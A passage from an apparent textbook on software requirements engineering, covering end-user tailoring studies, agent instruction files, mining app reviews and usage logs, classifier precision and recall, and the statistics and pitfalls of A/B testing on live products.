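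The two most common reasons for customising, each cited by 43% of participants, were noticing that they kept repeating the same steps and wanting to reverse the effects of a change to the system. Annoyance had prompted 41%, and 39% had seen something they liked on a colleague's screen. Only 22% mentioned thinking of something new. The main barrier, cited by 63%, was lack of time, which often meant that participants would not risk spending an unknown amount of it. One manager said that her staff customised themselves instead of the software, by writing cheat sheets. The list of names stuck to the clinic's monitor is the same kind of cheat sheet.

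Someone who notices that she types the same six commands every morning has found a requirement through use, although an observer might have found it too. More surprisingly, users may want to reverse a change. Mackay (1990), in *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software*, reports that Athena replaced its standard window manager, the program that controls how windows look and behave, during the study. The switch affected 40 of the 51 participants. Of these, 78% kept their old way of working, either by making the new program behave like the old one or by refusing to use it. Everyone in this group had customised their software before, while none of the 22% who learned the new program had.

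These people needed particular keys and menus because they had grown used to them. The previous system had induced this requirement, which made users want less change. The figure may understate the demand for the old program, because seven of the non-technical staff did not know they could go back to it.

Most participants relied on other people's work, and every participant had borrowed files from a colleague. Although 78% had made some customisations, only 11% had set up their software systematically, and everyone in that 11% was a current or former programmer.

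The systems programmers were the most skilled but not the most helpful. Two-thirds of them left their files open for anyone to copy, and several liked this because they did not have to talk to the people who did so. Most other staff found such files difficult to use. The applications programmers had more varied skills, but lent files to an average of 3.8 people each, compared with 2.3 for the systems programmers. A fifth of all participants were what Mackay calls translators, who talked to their colleagues and made simpler files to suit them.

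Mackay had seen the same contrast among 18 people at a corporate research laboratory who used Information Lens, a program that sorts email by rules the user writes. One technical expert wrote almost 100 rules. A colleague copied them all, found that they didn't suit him and stopped using the program for many months. Another man, who had no computer training, successfully passed on a simpler set to someone whose needs were similar to his.

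Copying also spreads mistakes. In Athena's administration group, one translator gave out confusing files that contained errors, until a manager took over the job and, without telling him, told her staff to ignore him. Mackay's 1990 dissertation, *Users and Customizable Software*, adds that people rarely check whether the files they borrow when they join are effective, and that the experts who write such files get little feedback on them. *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring*, a later dissertation, recommends letting users browse, annotate and explore each other's files.

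A popular setting is weak evidence of a common requirement. At Athena, 78% of participants had the same basic screen layout, but newcomers may simply have copied their colleagues' layouts. Seven of the nine people with unique layouts worked in the video group, which rarely exchanged files with anyone else. Video work may require a different layout, but the group's isolation would also explain the difference.

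MacLean and colleagues deliberately encouraged sharing in their 1990 project, Buttons, at EuroPARC, a Xerox laboratory in Cambridge. Dourish, who worked at the laboratory, describes a button in *Evolution in the Adoption and Use of Collaborative Technologies* (1999) as an on-screen object that ran code when pressed. People could email buttons to each other, and heavy users had as many as fifty. Later versions kept some settings separate from the code so that non-programmers could adapt them. The team also had to establish that people owned the buttons they received from colleagues and were free to change them. MacLean and colleagues called this a "tailoring culture". Dourish gives no figures for how many people made buttons and how many only copied them, so Buttons may have relied on a few experts too.

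Spreadsheet users divide the work differently. For *Twinkling lights and nested loops*, Nardi and Miller (1991) interviewed 11 of them and found that nearly all the spreadsheets in their workplaces had involved more than one person. "Betty", the finance chief of a company with eight employees, builds her own spreadsheets, including the formulas and the layout. "Buzz", a programmer, adds a graph or a complicated formula when she needs one. His help is still important, but Betty, who understands the company's finances, does most of the work. Athena's reliance on a few skilled people may therefore have been due as much to its customisation files as to its staff.

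The finding that a few people tailor and the rest copy them has less independent support than the number of publications suggests. Mackay's dissertation, both of her articles and her paper *Responding to cognitive overload* all draw on Athena. Wills, Cadwell and Marrs, in *Customization in a UNIX Computing Environment*, did find a similar gap on another campus, where core users customised their software and others were interested but did not know how. Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, in *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, interviewed 20 people with extensive experience of sharing customisations online, so the interviews can't show how many users never share anything.

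### Describing a change to a language model

Fischer and Giaccardi summarise a user's decision to tailor in an equation:

utility = value / effort

Value and effort here mean what the user expects them to be. A receptionist will set up the interpreter rule if she thinks it will save her enough trouble to justify the work. Language models reduce the effort, because she can describe the change in a sentence and have the model write the code. People who in 1990 could only customise or copy can now extend a system themselves. A failed attempt may take only a few minutes, though somebody still has to check that the result works.

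In June 2025, four writers at the research lab Ink & Switch published an essay on "malleable software". Willison (2025), in *Malleable software*, quotes the essay, which defines such software as tools that users can reshape "with minimal friction to suit their unique needs". Litt (2025), one of the four, writes in *New essay* that AI coding has potential but is not enough, and criticises the way applications package software. The clinic could easily run into this problem if it rents its booking system from a supplier that allows no additions. A model might write the interpreter search in minutes, but the clinic would have nowhere to put the code.

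A model can also generate controls for the user to adjust. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns phrases in a prompt into such controls. If the prompt asks for a funny blog post in three paragraphs with a table, "funny" becomes a slider, the number of paragraphs becomes a counter and the table gets an on–off switch. Adjusting a control changes the probabilities of the model's next words. Users can also highlight the passages that each control influenced.

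In a study with 12 participants, these controls helped people achieve target preferences more precisely than prompts alone did, and participants felt more in control. The system might also help people discover what they want, because moving a slider lets them compare versions they could not have described, and another feature suggests preferences that the prompt left out. Testing this would require participants who start without a target.

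Users can tailor an agent without changing any code. Many agents read a file of standing instructions before they start a task, and a user can add a line whenever the agent does something she dislikes. After two patients lose their interpreters, the clinic's manager might add "Before moving an appointment, check for an interpreter." When she sees how long the urgent cases will have to wait, she might then add that another doctor should see them this week. The file gradually becomes a specification she has written in response to problems. If she keeps the old versions, they will show when she first wrote down each requirement, but not whether she already had it in mind.

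Chakraborty and Steghöfer (2026), in *Prompts Blend Requirements and Solutions*, similarly regard prompts for coding assistants as lightweight requirements documents that evolve. They sampled 359 opening prompts from a collection of developers' conversations with ChatGPT. Of the 290 about coding, 247 combined a requirement with both a general approach and detailed instructions for carrying it out. Opening prompts can't show how requirements evolve, and Chakraborty and Steghöfer leave that as a hypothesis for later research.

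Mixing requirements with solutions could cause trouble in an instruction file that someone keeps for a year. The line about interpreters stays useful as long as patients need them, but a line that says to export the diary before changing it may work around a fault that the supplier has since fixed. Someone has to occasionally review the file and decide which lines still matter, which is reseeding on a small scale. Anyone who copies the manager's file before a review will copy the outdated lines too.

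### Who pays for continuing change

Tailoring makes later updates harder. A 2003 article in a magazine of the business software company SAP, quoted by Fischer and Giaccardi, warns that customers have to maintain every modification and may have to redo it after an update. It advises them to return to the standard version wherever possible. Documentation from another supplier, IFS's *Tailoring Overview*, also warns that more intrusive tailoring generally means more work to install new releases. A language model may do much of this work in future, but a clinic with forty small additions will still need to check that each one works after an update.

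Tailoring can also hide requirements from the people who could build them in, partly because a user who can fix a problem herself has less reason to report it. Alarming Development's *Frieda* describes an office manager whose company issued a new budget spreadsheet every year. It never quite suited her projects, so she changed it each time, working with four variants at once. Anybody could have seen her requirements in her own version, but evidently nobody built them into the next official one.

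Local versions may also conflict. *Changing Rooms*, a magazine article about Henderson's research team, points out that people can file their own papers however they like, but need to agree on a system once others use the same files. If one receptionist records interpreters in the renamed field and another types them into the notes, an agent that checks only the field will miss the second receptionist's entries. Dourish observes that customising a system for one group can make it harder for others to understand. His team's document system, Macadam, records how each group's categories relate to the original ones, so that it can present the same documents to someone else in familiar terms. This works for categories, but it would not settle a disagreement about which patients count as urgent.

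Sharing changes creates security risks because people may run code they cannot read. Anyone who pressed an emailed button had to trust whoever wrote it, which was probably reasonable within one laboratory. Trusting an instruction file from the internet is less reasonable for a clinic, since a single line could make an agent send patients' records to a stranger. Even the receptionist's own rule sends information about patients to an outside agency, and she may not know whether the clinic has permission to do that. A supplier can reduce such risks by limiting what customers may change, but every limit also prevents users from meeting some requirements themselves.

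Fischer and Giaccardi say that letting users modify a system does not make them responsible for designing it well. They also admit that few users of complex systems will make the extra effort to learn how to modify them. One student told them that people live in a consumer society because "that's what we want to be". They reply that nearly everyone learns to drive, despite the difficulty, because people value being able to do it. But drivers benefit directly from learning, while the receptionist's rule mostly benefits patients and doctors.

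Employers may not value the work either. Few managers at Athena knew that their staff exchanged customisation files, and none knew how much. Nobody received a reward for it. One of the two managers who acted as translators did so instead of some of her other duties, and her employer marked her down for it.

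## Mining reviews, feedback and usage logs for requirements

A receptionist who writes her own rule for interpreters has little reason to tell the supplier that the software lacked one. Most people can't change the apps on their phones, but they can post reviews. Usage logs, which record what people do with a product, also cover users who never write anything. Reviews and logs can cover millions of people, but they contain far less about each person than Orlikowski learned by sitting beside the specialists at Zeta.

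### From a pile of reviews to a change in the code

Researchers have written programs for every step between a review and a new release. A team that automated the whole process would do the following:

1. Collect the reviews that people post between one release and the next.
2. Filter out reviews that give developers nothing to work on, such as "this app is terrible".
3. Classify the rest as fault reports, feature requests or praise. A review can be more than one of these.
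4. Group reviews that ask for the same thing in different words, such as "add dark mode" and "the white screen hurts my eyes at night".
5. Rank the groups by how many people ask, how low their ratings are or how fast the complaints are growing.
6. Link each group to the code that developers need to change, or have already changed, to see which requests are still open.

Filtering removes most of the reviews. *User Reviews Matter! Tracking Crowdsourced Reviews to Support Evolution of Successful Apps* (Palomba, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which only about 35% of reviews contained information that could directly help developers. Ranking the remaining requests takes judgement, because the number of requests for a feature doesn't show what it would cost or what other stakeholders need. At the clinic, ranking by number of requests would put interpreters near the bottom,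 although the few patients who need an interpreter can hardly manage without one.

Palomba and colleagues built a program called CRISTAL for the last step. It compares the words in a review with the words developers used to describe a change:

similarity = |R ∩ C| / min(|R|, |C|)

Here R is the set of words in the review and C is the set in the description, so the formula divides the number of shared words by the number in the shorter text. The program first discards words such as "work", "fix" and "please", which are too common in reviews to distinguish one from another. It also gives extra weight to words that appear on the app's screens.

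Matching complaints to code changes by their wording can go wrong when people use the same words for different things. A user of FrostWire, a file-sharing app, complained that it had stopped working and wouldn't download any song. After discarding common words, CRISTAL kept only "stop", "download" and "song". Two of these matched a change that added a record of past downloads, so CRISTAL linked the complaint to that change. The developers had fixed the fault in a different change, which they described in other words.

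### Precision and recall

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 reviews are feature requests. A classifier, a program that labels reviews, flags 175 reviews as requests, 140 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of flagged reviews that are requests, 140/175 = 0.8. Its recall is the share of requests that it flags, 140/200 = 0.7. Developers who read only the flagged reviews will read 35 that aren't requests and miss 60 that are.

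Researchers often combine the two measures into one score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 0.75.

Precision depends on how common requests are as well as on the classifier. Suppose the developers run the same program on another 1,000 reviews, of which only 70 are requests. If it still finds 70% of the requests and still wrongly flags 35 out of every 800 other reviews, it will flag 49 real requests and about 41 other reviews, so its precision falls to about 0.54. A program that is precise on a test set with many requests may be much less precise for a team whose users rarely make them.

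Which error matters more depends on what the developers want to know. If they want to compare demand for dark mode with demand for larger text, missing 30% of the requests does little harm, as long as the program misses both kinds equally often. But if they are looking for an idea that only one user has had, a program with low recall could easily miss it.

### What people write, and when

For *User Feedback in the AppStore* (2013), Pagano and Maalej collected about 1.1 million reviews of 1,100 popular iPhone and iPad apps in September 2012. Two researchers read a sample of 1,100 reviews and labelled the topics in each. The table shows some of their results. The shares add up to more than 100% because about half of the reviews covered more than one topic.

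| Topic | Share of reviews | Average rating (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 75.4% | 4.78 |
| A situation in which the app helped | 22.5% | 4.85 |
| Something the user is unhappy with | 13.3% | 2.10 |
| Fault or crash | 10.0% | 1.84 |
| Request for a missing feature | 6.9% | 3.89 |
| Request for missing content | 2.9% | 4.25 |

About 31% of the reviews contained a complaint or request that could lead to a requirement. People who asked for a feature were usually fairly happy with the app, so a team that reads only its one-star reviews will find many crash reports but few feature requests.

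The unhappy reviews were the least informative. People tended to describe what they had been doing with an app when they liked it but not when they complained, which is when developers most need that information. Half of all reviews were no longer than 61 characters.

Most feedback arrived in the first few days after a release and then fell quickly. Von Hippel and Tyre saw a similar early burst of problems in their factory, but an app's users don't all start using it on a release date. A review on the second day may come from a new user who can't find a button or from someone who has used the app for three years and now wants something else. The timing of reviews is therefore a worse clue to a requirement's origin than the timing of problems with a newly installed machine.

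Some reviews suggest that a requirement came from using the app. Pagano and Maalej noticed frequent complaints about features that developers had removed or changed, and thought that people had got used to a particular way of working. These complaints resemble the reaction to the new window manager at Project Athena. The earlier version of the app had probably created at least some of these requirements. The origin of ordinary feature requests is harder to determine. One user wanted a notification on falling below a certain dollar amount, but the review doesn't show whether this was an old wish or an idea that came from using the app.

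### How well programs sort reviews

*Analysing app reviews for software engineering* (Dąbrowski, Letier and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 182 papers from 2012 to 2020. Among studies that sorted reviews by type of request, median precision was 80% and median recall was 82%. Programs did worse at identifying the specific features people mentioned, with median precision of 58% and median recall of 62%. This is a problem for developers, who need to know which feature people are asking for.

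The tests were small. A typical one used 2,800 reviews, whereas a popular app can receive more than 5,000 in a day. Only a quarter of these studies reported how they checked the quality of the human labels. People don't always agree on these labels, so some of a program's apparent mistakes may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

Other researchers who repeated the tests could not reproduce some of the better results. Shah, Sirts and Pfahl (2019), in *Is the SAFE Approach Too Simple for App Feature Extraction?*, rebuilt a program that uses fixed rules to find features in reviews. On eight sets of reviews, including one of laptops and one of restaurants, its average precision was 0.12 and its recall 0.54, both lower than its creators had reported. Precision depended strongly on how often the reviews mentioned features. Dąbrowski, Letier and colleagues (2023), in *Mining and searching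 app reviews for requirements engineering*, report that programs for extracting opinions about features, and for finding reviews of a given feature, also did worse than in the original studies.

Language models have made sorting reviews much easier to set up, because developers can describe the categories in a prompt instead of first labelling thousands of reviews. In *Exploring Zero-Shot App Review Classification with ChatGPT* (2025), the small model GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 0.842 without any labelled examples. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models that can run on an ordinary workstation. Llama 3 did best at sorting reviews into feature requests, fault reports and everything else, with a score of 0.74. The best score for identifying the kind of quality a review was about, such as usability or security,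 was 0.55.

These scores come from different reviews and categories, so the gap between 0.842 and 0.74 doesn't show which model is better. The scores also don't show that language models beat older methods. *Automatic Classification of User Requirements from Online Feedback* (2025) mentions an earlier comparison in which ChatGPT did about as well as, but no better than, models that researchers had trained for the task.

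The errors are also systematic. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), the hardest task was sorting single sentences into several categories. Two versions of ChatGPT overused the labels "feature request" and "stability" and often missed comments about user-friendliness and security. A team that counted these labels would have underestimated how much its users cared about security.

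All of these models are small or well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably score higher. But even a perfect classifier can't recover details that the reviewer left out of a 61-character review.

Dąbrowski, Mallya and colleagues also had the small models write specifications based on 90 reviews. The specifications were mostly clear and easy to read, but sometimes contained requirements that no reviewer had mentioned. An invented requirement could still be a good idea, and a team could ask users whether they want it, but developers may mistake it for something users have already asked for.

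### What usage logs add

Logs show what people do, even when they have no opinion about it. Suppose the clinic's supplier records which parts of the booking screen the receptionists use. After about one booking in twenty, a receptionist opens the patient's notes and types a few words. The receptionists are recording interpreters there because the booking screen has no field for them. The supplier could guess from the logs that a field is missing, but somebody would have to read the notes or ask the receptionists to find out what it is for.

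Repeated steps are another useful sign of a requirement. Staff at Athena often customised their software after noticing repetition in their own work, but a program can also search a log for repeated steps that nobody has noticed. Such a search would probably have found the factory operators who kept retyping coordinates.

Microsoft used data of this kind when it replaced many of Office's menus and toolbars with the Ribbon, a strip of grouped buttons, in the 2007 version. Customers who had agreed to take part sent the company records of the commands they used. Such counts can help designers decide which buttons should be largest and easiest to reach, but it is harder to know what to do about a command that people rarely use. They may not want it, they may not be able to find it, or they may need it once a year to rescue a lost document. Frequent use can also mislead, as with the junior specialists'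 searches at Zeta.

Logs are more useful than reviews for spotting induced requirements, because they record the same people continuously. At the clinic, a log would show patients cancelling in the morning and rebooking for the same afternoon, a few at first and many more after six months. The supplier could see the habit growing before anybody complained. However, it would have no log from the paper diary period for comparison, and it couldn't tell from the log alone whether patients had come to expect a quick appointment or were just taking whatever the receptionist offered.

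Chatbot conversations contain more information about what users want than clicks do, because users have to put their requests into words. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published analyses in which language models sort very large samples of conversations by topic or task. The results show broadly what people use assistants for, such as writing, programming, finding information and getting practical advice. This kind of analysis is a good way to discover appropriation, where people use a general assistant for something its designers never planned.

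A category such as "writing" is too broad to be a requirement, though. If the clinic's manager asks an assistant for a letter to patients, reads the draft and replies that it sounds too cold, her reply contains a requirement she may not have had before she saw the draft. An analysis that only counts the conversation under "writing" misses that requirement. To find it, researchers would have to study the corrections that follow each answer, which records of coding-agent sessions also preserve. A count of conversations also can't show what people would ask for if they knew the assistant could do more, because they mostly ask for things they think it can do.

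### People who leave no trace

In Pagano and Maalej's data, 90% of reviewers had written only one review, and about one in a thousand had written more than five. The data can't show how reviewers differ from an app's other users, but some difference is likely. Someone who is mildly annoyed may not bother to write, and someone who gave up on the app after a day may have forgotten it.

People who never installed an app are missing from both its reviews and its usage logs. If a clinic offers booking by app, the app's reviews will come from patients who have a phone and could work out how to register. The patients who most need an interpreter may be the least able to write a review that the developers can read. Collecting more reviews from the same sort of people would still leave out these patients.

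The clinic probably wouldn't get many reviews anyway. Among the most downloaded apps in each category, medical apps received a median of 0.34 reviews a day, compared with 31 for games. At that rate, the clinic would get about ten reviews a month, which the practice manager could read herself without a six-step pipeline. In their 2022 literature review, Dąbrowski and colleagues likewise question how many companies need automated tools, since the average app in Pagano and Maalej's data received only 22 reviews a day.

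Users also rarely ask for something they can't imagine. Nobody at the clinic would have requested a waiting list before seeing the white gaps. In *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, Breaux and Singhal (2026) argue that a language model will probably be poor at suggesting needs that people have never written down, because those needs are unlikely to appear in its training text. However, they cite research in which models suggested useful additions to new kinds of app. Users could react to such suggestions, but the suggestions would then serve as a sort of prototype.

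### Privacy

People who post a review expect strangers to read it, but a receptionist using a booking screen doesn't expect strangers to read the log of her clicks. Her employer could use that log to find missing features or to check how fast she works. If she suspects her speed is being checked, she may change what she does, as the specialists at Zeta changed what they wrote once colleagues could read it. Chatbot logs can be even more sensitive, because people may describe an illness or a quarrel with their boss while asking for help with a letter.

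Companies can protect users' privacy by asking permission, deleting names, keeping counts instead of contents, or publishing a category only if enough people fall into it. These measures all make the data less useful for finding requirements. Asking permission leaves out everyone who refuses, and those people may have the strongest views about how the product should treat their data. From counts, the supplier could learn that receptionists keep opening the notes, but not that they are writing about interpreters. A minimum group size protects the clinic's only speaker of a rare language by leaving her out of the results, so the supplier doesn't learn what she needs.

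For a clinic, it is often sensible to use the log only to decide what to ask staff about. The supplier can learn from anonymous counts that something odd happens after one booking in twenty, then phone the receptionists and ask them to explain it without naming patients.

### Whether mined requirements lead to better products

Palomba and colleagues came closest to testing this. For 100 Android apps, they used CRISTAL to compare the reviews of one release with the changes developers made for the next. On average, CRISTAL matched 49% of the informative reviews to a change. The figure was 18% or less for a quarter of the apps and above 73% for another quarter.

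The 49% average is hard to reconcile with the part of the study that researchers checked by hand. For ten of the 100 apps, two researchers per app searched all the reviews and changes for matches. The filter had classed 1,649 of the 5,691 reviews as informative, but the researchers found only 74 reviews that matched a later change. That is less than 5% of the informative reviews, even if all 74 were informative. CRISTAL found a similar number for these apps, 58. Perhaps their developers paid unusually little attention to reviews, but nobody made the same check for the other 90 apps, so the average needs to be treated with caution.

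A match also doesn't show that the review caused the change. If an app crashes whenever someone opens a photo, the developers may already know about it from their own tests.

Apps that matched more of their reviews tended to gain more in ratings, with a correlation of 0.59. Average ratings fell by 0.21 stars for the quarter of apps with the fewest matches and rose by 0.33 for the quarter with the most. Palomba and colleagues say this does not establish that matching reviews caused the gains. Another explanation is that a bad release attracts both low ratings and many reports of the same few faults. The developers then fix the faults and the ratings recover, which might have happened even if nobody had read the reviews.

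Palomba and colleagues also found 29 people who complained about one release, saw the problem fixed and reviewed the next release favourably. Their ratings rose by an average of 3.7 stars. One user of a keyboard app gave it one star because the arrow keys didn't move the typing position and there was no normal delete button, then gave the next release five stars. Cases like this show that a review can lead to a product that suits the reviewer better, but not how often that happens, because the researchers were looking for people who had come back satisfied. Someone who disliked the fix might have deleted the app.

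Other studies tested whether the tools were useful to developers. In their 2022 review, Dąbrowski and colleagues found 23 studies that asked people to judge a tool or its output, with a median of nine participants. Some participants reported that automatic sorting could save up to 75% of the time they spent going through feedback. That would help a team with thousands of reviews, but it doesn't show that the team then built the right things. Dąbrowski and colleagues concluded that it was "not yet clear" whether the techniques were good enough to be useful in practice. Four years later, Breaux and Singhal still found that the requirements researchers extract from documents and reviews have at best a weak connection to what stakeholders intend and what developers later decide.

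Better classifiers won't settle whether feature requests mined from reviews are more useful than developers' own ideas, because classifiers only sort the reviews. To test this, a company could build twenty of each and try each one on a random half of its users in an A/B test. If the requests did no better, the company would have little reason to keep mining reviews for new features, though it might still want the fault reports.

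## Randomised experiments on live products

An online controlled experiment, usually called an A/B test, is a randomised comparison of two versions of a live product. Usage logs can show that people did more of something after a new version came out, but not that the new version caused the increase. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from Microsoft's property site. When two designs ran side by side for a fortnight, the new one did about 2% better on clicks. Comparing the new design's second week with the old design's first week would have put the gain at about 11%, because outside factors had changed between the two weeks.

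Suppose the firm that built the clinic's software now supplies hundreds of clinics, and 5% of the people who visit their online booking pages make an appointment. The firm thinks a simpler page would do better, and tests it like this:

1. The firm chooses a metric, here the share of visitors who book, and decides on the smallest improvement worth detecting.
2. A program assigns each visitor at random to the old page or the new one, and shows that visitor the same page on every return visit.
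3. The program records who books, and an analyst compares the two shares.
4. The analyst works out how often luck alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two pages were equally good. This probability is the p-value, and by convention a result is statistically significant if it is below 0.05.
5. The firm releases the new page if it wins, and otherwise usually keeps the old one.

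### How many visitors a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an improvement of a given size when the improvement is real. Companies usually aim for 80%. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a simple formula for n, the number of visitors that each version needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and σ² is the variance of the metric, a measure of how much it varies between visitors.

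The 16 comes from asking for two things at once. The standard error of the difference between the two versions, which measures how far luck typically moves it, is σ√(2/n). To be significant, the observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, luck would push the observed one below the line half the time. To clear the line 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, so

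δ = 2.8σ√(2/n)

Solving this for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², and Kohavi and colleagues round the number up.

When the outcome is yes or no, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. At the booking page this is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the firm wants to detect a rise from 5% to 5.25%, δ is 0.0025, and

n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025² = 121,600

The firm therefore needs about 122,000 visitors for each version. With hundreds of clinics it might get them in a few weeks, but a single clinic with 100 visitors a day would need more than six and a half years.

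The clinic could save time by looking only for big improvements, but these hardly ever happen. Detecting a jump from 5% to 10% would take only about 300 visitors per version. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, count a rise from 5% to 5.25% as a large win, and the relative gains they have seen at several large companies are typically under 1%.

Statistically significant results from small tests are also likely to exaggerate the true effect, because only a very large difference can pass the significance threshold. In 2023 a marketing journal reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page had raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three large websites with more than seven million users in total. The gains were 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none was statistically significant. Their best estimate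 of the true gain was 0.21%, too small to detect reliably even on those three sites.

### How often ideas succeed

Kohavi and colleagues found in 2009 that about a third of the ideas they tested at Microsoft improved the targeted metric. Another third made no significant difference, and the rest made the metric worse, even though someone at the company had believed in every idea.

Teams may run tests mainly when they are unsure, which would bias the measured success rate. Kohavi and colleagues accept this but doubt that the bias is large, because Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%.

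Other companies report lower rates. Kohavi and colleagues collected estimates of 15% for Microsoft's Bing search engine, 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. Rydberg (2026), in *What experiments actually teach you*, put Spotify's win rate at about 12%. These figures don't all measure the same thing. Google's, for instance, is the share of about 12,000 tests in 2009 that led to business changes, while Spotify's *What is a Win Rate?* counts every significant gain on a test's main metric, including gains due to chance. A mature product may also have a low rate because its designers have already made the obvious improvements.

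People are bad at predicting which ideas will win. Before Microsoft tested six designs for a house-search box, 21 people tried to guess the winner and three were right, about as many as expected by chance. In another contest, more than 200 people each guessed the results of eight tests, with three possible answers to each. They averaged 2.3 correct, compared with 2.7 for random guessing, and nobody got the six correct answers needed to win a prize. The organisers may have picked tests with surprising results, since they wanted to convince people that predicting is hard.

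These results support the weak reading of Humphrey's principle, since some of users' reactions became known only when the ideas went live. They give little support to the strong reading, because the people guessing were mostly choosing between finished designs from their desks, and nobody compared their guesses with those of a researcher who had spent a week watching users.

An idea can also meet a requirement even if it fails a test. A field for requesting an interpreter would barely change the share of all visitors who make an appointment, so the supplier might drop it.

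### Why some wins are false

When few ideas work, luck produces a larger share of the wins. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas with 80% power, and an idea that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of a false win. (The usual 5% threshold allows for errors in both directions, and only half of those look like improvements.)

If a third of the ideas work, the company will detect about 267 of the 333 good ones. Of the 667 others, about 17 will win by luck, so about 6% of all wins are false. If only a tenth of the ideas work, the company will detect 80 good ones, but luck will add between 22 and 23 of the 900 others, which makes about 22% of the wins false. In general, if s is the share of ideas that work,

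false share of wins = 0.025(1 − s) / [0.025(1 − s) + 0.8s]

Kohavi and colleagues applied this formula to the published success rates:

| Source of the success rate | Ideas that succeed | Wins that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% |
| Avinash Kaushik, a writer on web analytics | 20% | 11.1% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% |

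A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if an idea has no effect. The company wants to know the chance that an idea has no effect given that it has won, which depends on what share of the company's ideas were good to begin with. Many people confuse the two and expect a threshold of 0.05 to mean that 5% of significant results are wrong. Low power increases the share of wins that are false. With a success rate of 10% and a power of only 20%, more than half of the wins would be false.

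*False Discovery in A/B Testing* examined 2,766 experiments on a commercial testing platform and estimated that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were null effects. The main reason was that about 70% of the ideas tested had no effect.

A surprising test result can mislead a company that uses tests to learn about its users. If rounded buttons win a test, the team may conclude that its users like soft shapes and redesign everything else to match. Kohavi and colleagues recommend repeating a surprising test before building on its result, a precaution that takes little effort.

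### What the metric stands for

Even a reliable result shows only which of two versions did better on the chosen metric, and somebody has to think of both versions and build them first. The clinic's supplier could test a diary with white gaps against one without, and might find that receptionists fill more slots when they can see the gaps. But a receptionist would still have to come up with the idea of a waiting list.

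The metric is nearly always a proxy metric, a measurable quantity, such as clicks, that stands in for what users or owners value. Microsoft tested opening its email service, Hotmail, in a new tab when people clicked on it from the MSN home page in Britain. Among a million visitors, the change raised clicks per person on the home page by 8.9%. Kohavi and colleagues call this an increase in engagement, and Microsoft adopted the change. The increase could mean that people were glad to find the news still open after reading their email, or only that they clicked on a headline because the page was in front of them again.

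Experiments sometimes show that users' interests conflict with the owner's. Microsoft's video site tested whether it could afford to move an advertisement from before the first video to after it. Over the next six weeks, slightly over 2% more people came back, which suggests that users preferred the change. But the number of advertisements shown fell by more than half, and the extra loyalty did not make up for the lost revenue.

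A proxy can also rise because the product has got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes a test at Bing in which a fault gave some users very poor search results. Distinct searches per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives wanted to increase both measures. Users who couldn't find an answer had to search again, and they clicked on the advertisements more because these looked more useful next to bad results.

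Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting Bing's monthly searches into three parts:

searches = users × (sessions per user) × (searches per session)

A session is a period of searching that ends after half an hour without activity. The number of users in each group can't change in a test, because random assignment fixes it. Queries per session should usually fall if the search engine improves, since people find their answer sooner, but it also falls when people give up. So Bing made sessions per user a key part of how it judged tests, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

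How often people use a search engine is a better proxy for their satisfaction with its results, but it is still imperfect. Someone whose doctor has just given them bad news may search more than ever, whatever they think of the results. The measure is also slow to change. A person who gets poor results on Monday may not switch to another search engine until several bad weeks later, after most tests have ended.

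### Users who change during the test

Seeing a product for months can change how people respond to it, and a randomised test can measure the change. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) investigated at Google whether people learn to ignore search advertisements (ads blindness) or to notice them (ads sightedness).

A long test alone does not isolate how users change over time. If one group sees more advertisements than another for three months, the difference in clicks at the end combines people's response to the advertisements in front of them that day with any change in their behaviour caused by the ones they saw before. The first effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it basically impossible to separate the two effects with statistical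 models, so they changed the design of the experiment.

In the first design, the two groups see different advertisements for a long period and then both see the same ones. The groups were alike at the start and are now treated identically, so any difference in how often they click must come from what they saw earlier.

This design gives an answer only at the end, so for their second design Hohnhold and colleagues added a pool of people who almost always saw the ordinary advertisements. Each day they showed the changed advertisements to a new random set of people from this pool, for that day only. That day's set and the long-term group saw the same thing, but only the long-term group had weeks of experience with it. By comparing the two groups each day, the researchers could track the learning as it happened.

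They followed ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements in this way. In each case people's willingness to click moved quickly at first and then settled at a new level, roughly along the curve

c(t) = c∞(1 − e^(−kt))

where c(t) is the change in willingness after t days, c∞ is the change at which it settles, and k is the speed of learning. A single value of k fitted all ten changes reasonably well.

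*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more likely to click on advertisements if the ones they had seen or clicked on earlier were relevant and led to good pages, and less likely if they were not. Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and reported that this was good for both users and the business. A short test could have supported the opposite decision, since more advertisements bring in more money before people learn to ignore them.

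Hohnhold and colleagues identified people by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Since many people delete these files, the long-term group may have differed from ordinary users. The researchers reply that this bias would hardly explain why advertisement quality predicted the direction of the change. They also measured only groups, so some individuals may not have learned anything.

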